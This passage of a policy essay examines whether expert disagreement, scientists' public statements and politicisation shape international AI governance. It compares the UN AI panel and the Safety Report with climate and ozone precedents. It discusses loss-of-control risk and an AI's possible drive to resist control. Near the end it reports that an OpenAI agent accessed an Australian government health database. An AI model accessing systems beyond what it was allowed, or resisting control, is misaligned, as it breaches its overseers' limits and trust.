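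The assessments do make claims about future systems, but in wording that both sides can accept. In its July report, the UN Panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". People who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both agree with that sentence.

People who agree on the odds of catastrophe can also disagree about how cautious to be. Three people with serious fears about AI made different choices about whether to work with its developers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly backed him but stayed at the company. That same week, Paul Christiano, who expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves, joined OpenAI's board. Field asked when people should build AI that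 surpasses the best scientists, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Field found little consensus even within professions, though most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon".

Saeri and colleagues similarly describe disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks as largely empirical, so better evidence could resolve it. They describe disagreement about who is responsible as largely normative, because it depends on how one thinks liability should work. An assessment body whose mandate forbids it to prescribe policy can help resolve only the empirical disagreement.

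### The September launch

When the UN Panel launched its brief on loss of control in New York on 21 September, a reporter asked about Coxon, who had warned that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Joëlle Barral, a member of the Panel and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the co-chair, objected both to people who say everything is going to die and to those who say the risk doesn't matter, and warned against turning the question into ideology. Bengio, the other co-chair, separated what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree.

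Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports these remarks as a warning against alarm, which fits Barral better than the co-chairs. Bengio was distinguishing claims about current systems from claims about future ones. Barral and Ressa were talking mainly about tone, which belongs with the question of caution. None of the three is reported to have disputed a finding in the brief. Barral's and Bengio's positions are compatible, even if one suspects Barral of defending an AI developer or Bengio of bringing his well-known fears to the Panel. The brief gave no probability of severe loss of control, so members with very different private estimates could launch it together.

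### How assessment texts record dissent

The General Assembly asked the UN Panel to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. In its July report the Panel claims only "a broad consensus", and its members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. This wording let 40 people publish within four months, but the report does not show which members doubted which sentences. Readers cannot tell from it, for example, whether Barral accepts the sentence about catastrophic outcomes.

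It can also hide choices that the members did not mark as contested. Salvaggio's example is the Panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", but the Panel's does not mention people. Salvaggio thinks this shifts attention away from the companies that build AI and sees Bengio's influence in it. The criticism is somewhat overstated because the Panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, as Salvaggio concedes. But a reader who looked only for recorded dissent would not learn that the definition was open to dispute.

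Bengio and colleagues describe the range of expert opinion in the Safety Report and explain why it exists, which is more useful to a minister than a disclaimer. But their account of the dispute over loss of control doesn't say what share of experts hold each view. Those who find loss of control implausible could be a twentieth of the field or half of it, and surveys with response rates of 10% don't allow a confident estimate.

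IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, according to how strong the evidence is and how far the studies agree. Where confidence is high enough, they may add a likelihood such as "very likely". Neither AI body tells readers so systematically how sure its authors are of each claim. But each IPCC rating is the group's, so readers can't see individual dissent. Authors may also leave out dangers they cannot quantify. The sea-level range in the IPCC's 2007 report excluded a possible speeding-up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the published research gave no good basis for a number, and some readers took the top of the range for the worst case. Under the same rules, an AI assessment would probably give loss of control low confidence and no probability. A hostile government could then present "low confidence" as "unlikely", even though the rating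 describes the state of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

### Does disagreement block a treaty?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had found ozone losses over populated regions or agreed on how large future losses would be. Supporters of an AI treaty can fairly argue that waiting for experts to agree on the odds of catastrophe would require more certainty than governments had about ozone. They can also argue that even the low estimates are too high to ignore. In the institute's slow-progress scenario, the median expert gives a 1% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people. That is an expected loss of at least 8 million lives, which would justify considerable caution if the estimate is even roughly right.

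Opponents can answer that the ozone negotiators disagreed about less. By 1987 almost everyone accepted that CFCs can destroy ozone, and the dispute was over how much and how soon. Experts still dispute whether advanced AI will develop a dangerous drive to resist control at all. The threshold experiments also suggest that if experts cannot say where the danger begins, states will fail to cooperate even when they all believe the danger is real.

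Some of the optimism depends on governments adopting binding rules. Panellists disagreed about whether a catastrophe could reach 10% of humanity partly because some expected smaller disasters to make governments impose safeguards first. A government that delays safeguards because of these panellists' low estimates removes part of the basis for those estimates.

How much expert disagreement hinders a treaty probably depends on what the treaty would require. States could agree to report serious AI incidents to one another based on what current systems have already done, which hardly any experts dispute. A cap on training more powerful models would depend on claims about future systems and a choice about how cautious to be, and experts disagree most about both. A single government can act on its own judgement, without other states' consent. On 12 June 2026, for example, the United States issued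 an export-control directive that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though experts had no agreed estimate of the danger.

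## Do scientists' public statements change what governments do?

Experts who disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe have signed joint statements about it. Some signatories asked only for more attention to the danger, while others wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No government has taken on a new obligation under international law in response, but the 2023 statements probably helped bring about the Safety Report.

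### Seven statements and what followed

| Statement | Who signed | What they asked for | What governments did within about a year | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000 people, including Bengio and Elon Musk | A six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4, imposed by governments if need be | No halt. Some members of the European Parliament called for a world summit | Words |
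| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That reducing the risk of extinction become a global priority | The Bletchley summit, the Safety Report, and AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States | Words and institutions |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Limits on AI that copies itself, seeks power or launches cyberattacks | Ministers in Seoul agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks | Words |
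| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations | An international agreement on prohibitions, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing | Words |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | No ban | None |
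| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts | A treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command, and means to slow frontier AI | By December, a US–Chinese understanding on human control of major military decisions | Words |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Over 1,300 people from AI companies | US support for international tools to pace automated AI research | By December, a US–Chinese dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | A small institution |

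The responses came after the statements, but that does not mean the statements caused them. Governments have also had less than five months to respond to the last two statements.

Signatories who asked for something specific mostly did not get it. The pause letter named a threshold and a duration, but developers went on training larger models. The extinction statement was a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety explained in its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) that it wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. A minister could agree with the statement without giving anything up and still choose how to respond.

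The people who signed the superintelligence statement, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, asked for much more, a ban on developing superintelligence. They could point to a poll of 2,000 American adults, reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), in which 64% wanted work on superhuman AI banned or suspended until it is proven safe. But Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* noted that the major powers still considered the AI race essential to their security. The ban would also need somebody to certify that scientists agree, and neither AI assessment body has that job.

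Governments finished some binding texts in these years. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and a Council of Europe convention on AI opened for signature that September. Work on both had started before the first of the seven statements, so the signatories could have had at most some influence on the contents.

### From the 2023 statements to Bletchley

The extinction statement appeared on 30 May 2023. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. On 26 October, a week before the summit, he quoted the statement in a speech and proposed an expert panel, inspired by the IPCC, to report on the state of AI science. The Safety Report grew out of that proposal.

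Other leaders drew on the statement too. In June 2023, Secretary-General Guterres said the world must take the developers' warnings seriously and announced plans for a UN advisory body on AI. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament and asked for an AI body like the IPCC. The UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel in 2024, and the General Assembly created the UN Panel a year later.

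A leader quoting a statement while proposing an assessment is better evidence of influence than the statement merely coming first. But politicians quote whatever supports what they already want to do, and other events may also have prompted these proposals. ChatGPT had made AI a subject of ordinary conversation. The British government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models in April. On 20 May, G7 leaders agreed to begin talks on generative AI. Four days later, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed the statement the following week. Guterres's office had also suggested the advisory body in a policy paper that May. Sunak wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI after leaving the European Union.

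The idea of a summit also predated the extinction statement. In April, members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act had asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene one. They were responding to the pause letter, parts of which they considered alarmist. The letter may therefore have had some effect, even though no moratorium followed.

Some international meeting on AI would probably have taken place in 2023 or 2024 without these statements. The signatories more plausibly affected its subject. Sunak's summit dealt mainly with extreme risks from frontier models, though it could have dealt with jobs or discrimination instead. The signatories may also have affected who wrote the assessment, because Bengio had signed both 2023 statements before the British government chose him to lead it.

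Sunak also said in his October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. For him, a scientific report was partly a reason to put off rules, and the signatories had not asked for a report.

### The red-lines deadline

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025, a few months before she joined the UN Panel. The signatories wanted an agreement to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, no such agreement exists, and governments are not negotiating one that they could finish in time.

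The Global Call for AI Red Lines' launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted over 200 prominent people and 70 organisations. The campaign now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. It gives examples of prohibitions but does not endorse particular ones, and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them in later talks.

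Two of the examples come with a note that states have already accepted them. The United States and China agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation to ban AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither agreement is a treaty, and Biden and Xi Jinping made the nuclear pledge in a statement in November 2024, ten months before the campaign began.

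A third example is a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The campaigners describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree", but on this, the only one of their examples where governments have tested that claim, Russia and the United States wanted something weaker than a ban. In November 2026, the parties to the weapons convention in Geneva could not agree even to negotiate prohibitions on these weapons.

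The campaigners' precedents are also uneven. They cite biological weapons and human cloning, but only biological weapons are covered by a worldwide treaty. The UN General Assembly gave up on a cloning treaty and in 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34.

Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted when the call was launched that it was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition. It quoted the Trump administration's complaint, in its AI Action Plan, about international efforts that promote "burdensome regulations". The forecast has held up so far, but American opposition is only part of the reason. Governments that favour regulation also disagree about the UN's role. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes'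 *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the European Union, Britain and Japan as well as the United States. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural, so the vote doesn't show how states feel about red lines.

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres proposed a later deadline, urging states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

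### When AI developers ask for limits

Most of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for the companies that a limit would restrain. A copy of the list saved on 28 July, the day the statement came out, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Almost a quarter signed anonymously.

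The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the developers did not call for a stop or a pause. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone. They face the same prisoner's dilemma as the states in the ten-state game.

Requests from inside an industry can influence governments. American CFC producers accepted international controls in 1986, which made it easier for the US to hold its position in Montreal. But the CFC producers expected to sell substitutes, and AI companies that slow down have no comparable product to sell. The employees' statement also had support from some of their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed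 the need to pace AI with the White House. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic endorsed the statement too. Mowshowitz calls it the most important open letter in years and takes the level of support as a reason for hope.

The employees had said they needed a government, but some American politicians said the companies should begin. In a statement of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who cannot make treaties, asked the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once.

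Washington's response was mixed. By mid-September, worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026). Trump then said he would leave AI "exactly where it is", which *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted with Xi's position. A day later, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

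The American name for the US-China talks, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", overstates their scope. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text says "AI Dialogue". The stated purpose of the talks is to exchange views on risks and benefits, which is much less ambitious than building tools to pace research. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

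Pacing the Frontier may have contributed to this, but the Hugging Face breach became public the same summer and gave both governments a more direct reason to want an incident channel. The case that the Rome Declaration influenced governments is weaker. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that people should make the major military decisions, but did not explain how that would work. Their agreement broadens the 2024 pledge, which the Rome Declaration did not influence.

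### Pauling's petition

In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN Secretary-General a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. Over 9,000 scientists had signed it, and the total later passed 11,000. They wrote that fallout was damaging health all over the world and would increase the number of children born with serious defects.

At first, events seemed to go the petitioners' way. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March, and by July the Geneva experts were discussing how to detect violations. But Moscow had proposed a halt before the petition and had just finished a series of tests. President Eisenhower's science advisers concluded that April that a ban would on balance help the United States. Their advice, which was private and concerned American military interests, probably influenced him more directly than the petition did.

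Protest still mattered to Eisenhower, who told a group of weapons scientists in June 1957 that world opinion on nuclear testing was a serious difficulty. Pauling had recently begun collecting American signatures against testing, but it is hard to say how much he contributed to that opinion. Fallout from the Pacific tests had frightened people since 1954, and Albert Schweitzer had broadcast an appeal against testing in the spring of 1957.

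The partial test ban took another five years. The nuclear powers observed a moratorium from late 1958, but the Soviet Union broke it in 1961, and there were more nuclear explosions in 1962 than in any other year. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that Pauling name the people who had helped him gather signatures, and he refused. The Nobel committee announced his peace prize on 10 October 1963, the day the treaty entered into force, and that coincidence has probably made the petition look more decisive than it was. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the wider protest movement much of the credit for the ban, but the Cuban missile crisis and the decision to leave out underground tests explain the timing better.

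If Pauling's case is a guide, governments that have done nothing a year after a statement may still act later, and forecasters who see a large petition should expect technical talks sooner than a treaty.

### What a list of signatures can show

Pauling's petition can also be compared directly with a scientific assessment, the report on fallout that the UN's radiation committee published seven months later. The committee's members had to compare the harm from fallout with the harm from natural radiation. Pauling's signatories did not have to do this, or to reply to physicists such as Edward Teller, who argued publicly that the danger was negligible and the tests necessary.

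Nobody counts the people who read a statement and decline to sign it, so a government can't tell from even 50,000 signatures whether the signers are most of the experts or a small minority. On the first day of Pacing the Frontier, 47% of the signatures came from Anthropic, which may reflect who shared the link as much as what AI developers think. Surveys of AI researchers are a little better at measuring expert opinion, despite their low response rates.

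Organisers of public statements choose wording that many people can accept, so the signatures often conceal disagreement. Assessments also use vague wording, but they must at least discuss the evidence against their conclusions, while a signatory only has to decide whether to sign.

Public statements can show governments how strongly the signatories feel, which an assessment can't. They can also say what the signatories want done, while the mandates of both AI bodies bar them from making recommendations. Signatories can also learn from a statement that others are worried. An engineer who privately wants slower AI development, but assumes that colleagues don't, has reason to stay quiet until their names appear on a list.

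The people who lead assessments often sign public statements too. Bengio and Ressa, who co-chair the UN Panel, signed the Red Lines call before their appointment. Sören Mindermann, the Safety Report's scientific lead, also signed it. This doesn't make their assessments wrong, but a government that opposes binding rules can say that the assessors chose their policy before they reviewed the evidence. In Bengio's and Ressa's case, it could quote the text they signed.

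### Assessments, treaties or neither

So far, scientists' public statements seem to have created much more demand for assessments than for treaties. The likely reason is that a government can commission a report for a few million pounds, appear responsive, and keep its options open, whereas a treaty would bind it while its rivals decided whether to join. The statements' signatories also often ask for more science themselves. For example, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), the full text of the Rome Declaration, supports the UN Panel by name.

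Governments could still build on those assessments. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that the UN Panel gives all countries the same evidence, and that they should use it to agree on common baselines for frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). So far this is an appeal, like the statements before it. If Chatham House is right that only a crisis will make rapid progress possible, the signatories' main contribution may be to have proposals ready when one comes.

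A new statement is also unlikely to repeat the success of 2023, because governments have already set up the two bodies that the 2023 signatories made easier to create. If the United States and China appointed experts to design the monitoring tools that the July 2026 signatories asked for, that would be a better sign of a coming treaty than another risk assessment.

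## Does politics weaken an assessment's effect?

The United States backed the first Safety Report but declined to back the second in February 2026. That same month, it voted against appointing the UN Panel's members. People who hope scientific assessments will lead to binding rules tend to see these decisions as a serious setback, because they think an assessment loses its influence once governments start fighting over it.

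"Politicisation" can mean that governments shape what an assessment says, by choosing its authors, bargaining over its wording or blocking a conclusion. This may leave the text weaker than the evidence supports. It can also mean that governments or parties reject an assessment because of who made it or what it implies. Reducing one problem can worsen the other. For example, governments that approve every sentence have less excuse to reject the result, but more opportunity to weaken it.

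Officials can also interfere before anybody writes an assessment, by cutting off research. Benedick told the US Senate that the British government, which still opposed strict controls on CFCs, stopped funding its Antarctic mission in 1985 "for obvious political motives", just after the mission discovered the ozone hole. An association of American chemical manufacturers paid instead, hoping that controls would prove unnecessary but wanting to know either way.

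### The IPCC's quarrels

Some of the officials who helped create the IPCC wanted to shape its findings. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for the last round of ozone talks, Benedick recommended that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate change. Until then, regular climate assessments had come from a small, largely self-selected advisory group of scientists. Benedick recalls that some traditionally anti-environmental officials in the Reagan administration liked the idea because they expected it to give governments "more control over the science". Environmental groups feared that it would. Benedick himself thought that most scientists would resist political pressure, and that governments would have more respect for a broad process that they sponsored.

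In 2005 he said that experience had largely proved him right. He was judging his own proposal, but the record mostly supports him. Delegates do soften sentences in the summaries, yet the IPCC's statements about human influence on the climate grew firmer over six reports, contrary to what the officials who wanted control had intended.

The first big public quarrel concerned chapter 8 of the IPCC's 1995 report, which assessed whether scientists could detect human influence on the climate. The chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, revised it after delegates met in Madrid to approve the summary, partly in response to comments from governments. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review by deleting cautious passages. Santer and his colleagues replied that the rules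 required them to respond to reviewers, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

Seitz accused the IPCC of letting politics shape the text and gave this as a reason to reject it. Any harm to the treaty talks should have shown up in Geneva five weeks later, but there the American under-secretary of state, Timothy Wirth, dismissed the allegations and announced US support for binding targets.

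The controversies of 2009 and 2010 were more damaging. In November 2009, less than three weeks before the Copenhagen conference, somebody published emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, several of whom had written for the IPCC. Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator said the emails would affect the talks. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret for stating in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no proper scientific basis. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the reviewers concluded that the process had worked well overall, and recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, a shorter term for the chair, and more careful treatment of reviewers' comments and of uncertainty. The IPCC adopted many of these recommendations.

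There is little evidence that the controversy affected the negotiations. Delegates in Copenhagen disagreed over who should cut emissions and how to check on one another, and the glacier error became widely known only after the conference. In December 2010, after the review was complete, governments meeting in Cancún wrote the Copenhagen pledges and the 2°C limit into a formal decision. The controversy may have had a larger effect on domestic politics. A bill to cap American emissions failed in the Senate in July 2010. Its opponents had cited the emails, though the recession and energy prices gave them other arguments.

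In 2015, governments meeting in Paris invited the IPCC to report on warming of 1.5°C. The panel's member governments approved the report's summary line by line in South Korea in October 2018, though the American delegation said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. At the climate conference in Katowice two months later, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference ended up welcoming its "timely completion". The dispute did not stop the legal work, as the conference also adopted most of the detailed rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement. Few governments raised their targets in response to the report that year, but there is little reason to think the wording was to blame.

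President Trump's January 2026 order to leave the IPCC and the climate convention goes furthest. It is too early to know how it will affect negotiations. A state's withdrawal from the convention takes effect only a year after the UN receives formal notice. The IPCC has no treaty to leave, so the United States can simply stop taking part in it. The administration had already kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in early 2025. Before that, on his first day back in office, Trump had decided to leave the Paris Agreement, so rejecting the IPCC cannot explain why the United States turned against climate commitments.

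In each of these quarrels, the governments that attacked or belittled the IPCC already opposed costly limits. There is no clear case of a government that supported limits and changed its mind because it thought politics had tainted the science. But five episodes can't rule out a slower effect on voters, which conference records would not show.

### The votes on the two AI bodies

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the UN Panel's members on 12 February 2026, six months after the General Assembly created the panel by consensus. According to UNRIC, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN member states did not vote. Desmarais reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favour.

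The Safety Report lost American backing more quietly. About 30 countries and international organisations supported the 2026 edition, including China, Britain and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, its chair, said the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The US Commerce Department, which the first edition had named, gave no public reason. The decision seems more likely to reflect a general retreat from international bodies than dislike of the content, since the United States left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization in the weeks before publication.

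American officials have explained their opposition to the UN's role much more openly, and their main argument is that the UN is exceeding its authority. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly before the vote that the panel was "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He used nearly the same words at a summit in New Delhi five months later, as New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* reports.

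Competition is another reason. Lovelace spoke of technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained about "cultural agendas that do not align with American values" and about the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over international bodies. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* argues that the administration would rather set standards in practice, by getting other countries to adopt American technology. If so, it has little need for a shared global account of the risks.

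Kratsios made the complaint that comes closest to the science when he said in a New Delhi speech, reported by TheNigeriaLawyer, that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He was not disputing any finding, and he could not have been referring to the UN Panel's findings, because the panel published nothing until July. The United States rejected the panel because of what it was and who had set it up.

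If Washington's objection was never to the evidence, stronger evidence does not answer it. But the administration has not taken the position that the dangers are imaginary, so it could accept limits later without retracting a scientific claim.

### What China's support is worth

China voted for the UN Panel and backed the 2026 Safety Report. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN. But two of China's requests would not restrict Chinese developers. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". In the Security Council on 23 September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for giving equal weight to development and security.

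Supporting the UN track also commits a government to little, because the panel cannot impose anything. China gains standing among developing countries by defending a process that the United States attacks. Not all 117 votes for the panel came from governments that want international limits. Russia voted for it and then told the same Security Council meeting that states should decide on controls over AI at the national level, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

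The two leading AI powers still differ, because an American official has already dismissed the panel as illegitimate, while a Chinese official who later opposed a treaty could not easily do so.

### Disputes over members and definitions

Critics have also attacked the UN Panel from positions very different from Washington's. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over the Russian nominee, saying the expert had close links with Russian state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, and he doubts whether the panel can be insulated from them. These concerns are reasons to scrutinize particular conclusions, such as those on corporate responsibility, but they aren't evidence that anyone has distorted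 one.

Salvaggio argues that the panel's definition of AI is political because it leaves out the people who build AI. Salvaggio's comparison of four official definitions both supports and weakens that argument.

| Definition | Where people appear |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People define the objectives, and AI systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, revised in 2023 | Neither phrase remains, and objectives may be "explicit or implicit" |
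| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Designed to operate" returns, but not "human-defined" |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Neither phrase appears, and the definition has no mention of objectives |

Salvaggio is right that the wording shifts away from developers, but most of the change happened in 2023, when the OECD's member governments revised their text. That makes it less likely that Bengio's concern about AI systems escaping control explains the panel's choice, and it shows that government approval does not protect against this problem. The panel's definition has no legal effect unless treaty negotiators copy it, and even then they would have to say who owes the duties. EU legislators adopted a definition much like the OECD's and still put obligations on the companies that develop and use AI.

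### Government control and credibility

Oweke describes the trade-off behind these disputes. Too much government involvement can compromise an assessment's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make it irrelevant to them. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, manage this by having governments help decide the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while experts judge the evidence. This makes assessments slow. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle about three, and AI would change several times in that period. According to Oweke, IPCC approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

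The General Assembly put the UN Panel much nearer the independent end. The developing countries' bloc, which Oweke represented, wanted governments to have a modest link to the panel, with some guidance on its administration and more say over nominations. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They got most of what they wanted, and the richest of them voted against the panel's members anyway. Governments also could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they let the panel write its own procedures, whereas the member states of the IPCC and IPBES decide theirs in a plenary. The council that Morse and colleagues proposed would have fallen between the two models.

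An assessment is in one respect easier to ignore when governments are not involved in it, because a government that never approved a text does not contradict itself by rejecting it. But the IPCC's history suggests that governments are sometimes willing to contradict themselves. In Katowice, the four objectors declined to welcome a report two months after the IPCC's governments had approved its summary.

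The ozone assessments suggest that having government agencies help produce an assessment matters more than having diplomats approve it. No diplomats approved *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* line by line, but government agencies on both sides of the dispute had sponsored it and their scientists had helped write it. When the talks began, officials on both sides had colleagues who knew the evidence and could vouch for it. The UN Panel has two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, but they serve as individuals, and no US agency sponsors the panel's work. The Safety Report once had an American official among its advisers. In Washington, the panel and the Safety Report probably need an endorsement less than they need civil servants whose job is to read the reports and argue from them.

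Line-by-line approval seems most useful among governments that already want an agreement, because it stops them from reopening the science during negotiations. It has done little to bind governments that do not want one. If that is right, adding it to the UN Panel would greatly slow the Panel down and would not bring the United States back.

### Treaties that start without a leading state

There could still be a treaty if the United States rejects the assessments. Negotiators specify in each treaty's text whose ratification it needs to take effect, and these requirements have differed widely.

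| Treaty | Who had to ratify first | Leading states outside at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | France and China | In force in 1970. Both joined in 1992 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | All 44 named states with nuclear reactors | The United States and China signed but have not ratified | Not in force |
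| Landmine ban, 1997 | Any 40 states | The United States, Russia and China | In force in 1999. None of the three has joined |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | The United States | In force in 2005, after Russia ratified |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Any 50 states | Every nuclear-armed state | In force in 2021. None has joined |

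A leading state can therefore stop a treaty from becoming law only if the negotiators let it, but the treaty may achieve little without that state. The nuclear weapons ban is binding on its members but has not eliminated any warheads. The landmine ban has had more effect. The United States never joined it, yet made almost no use of the mines for about three decades. Changing military needs may explain part of that restraint, and the United States did send some mines to Ukraine in 2024. Outsiders sometimes join later, as France and China did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they took 22 years, which is too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

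For AI, the deciding factor is where the dangerous activity happens. A cap on training frontier AI would be close to useless without the United States and China, where most of the known computing power is. A cap without the United States might be worse than no cap for the countries that joined, because their developers would stop while American ones continued.

Rules about incidents can start with fewer states. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia did not need American consent to share what it had observed itself, and a treaty could oblige a group of states to share such information routinely. They would learn less than they wanted, because the model and the company's records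 would be in the United States.

Rules about market access lie in between. A group of large economies could agree to admit only AI models that have passed a common test, and American companies would have to comply or lose those customers. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put similar pressure on states outside it. Such a treaty would not cover models that companies use only internally, where loss of control may begin. Washington could also retaliate, and the Trump administration has already threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules.

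There is some support for working this way. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance moving at three scales at once, through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–Chinese arrangement on incidents, and the UN's universal process. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants to use the presidency to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. But the G20 works by consensus and issues declarations, and the United States is a member, so it is an unpromising forum for states that want to bypass Washington. A treaty among willing states would need its own conference, as the landmine ban did.

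A state that rejects an assessment can still join some agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles without a joint assessment, and the Trump administration could in principle make a binding deal with China while ignoring both AI reports.

### The American position since September

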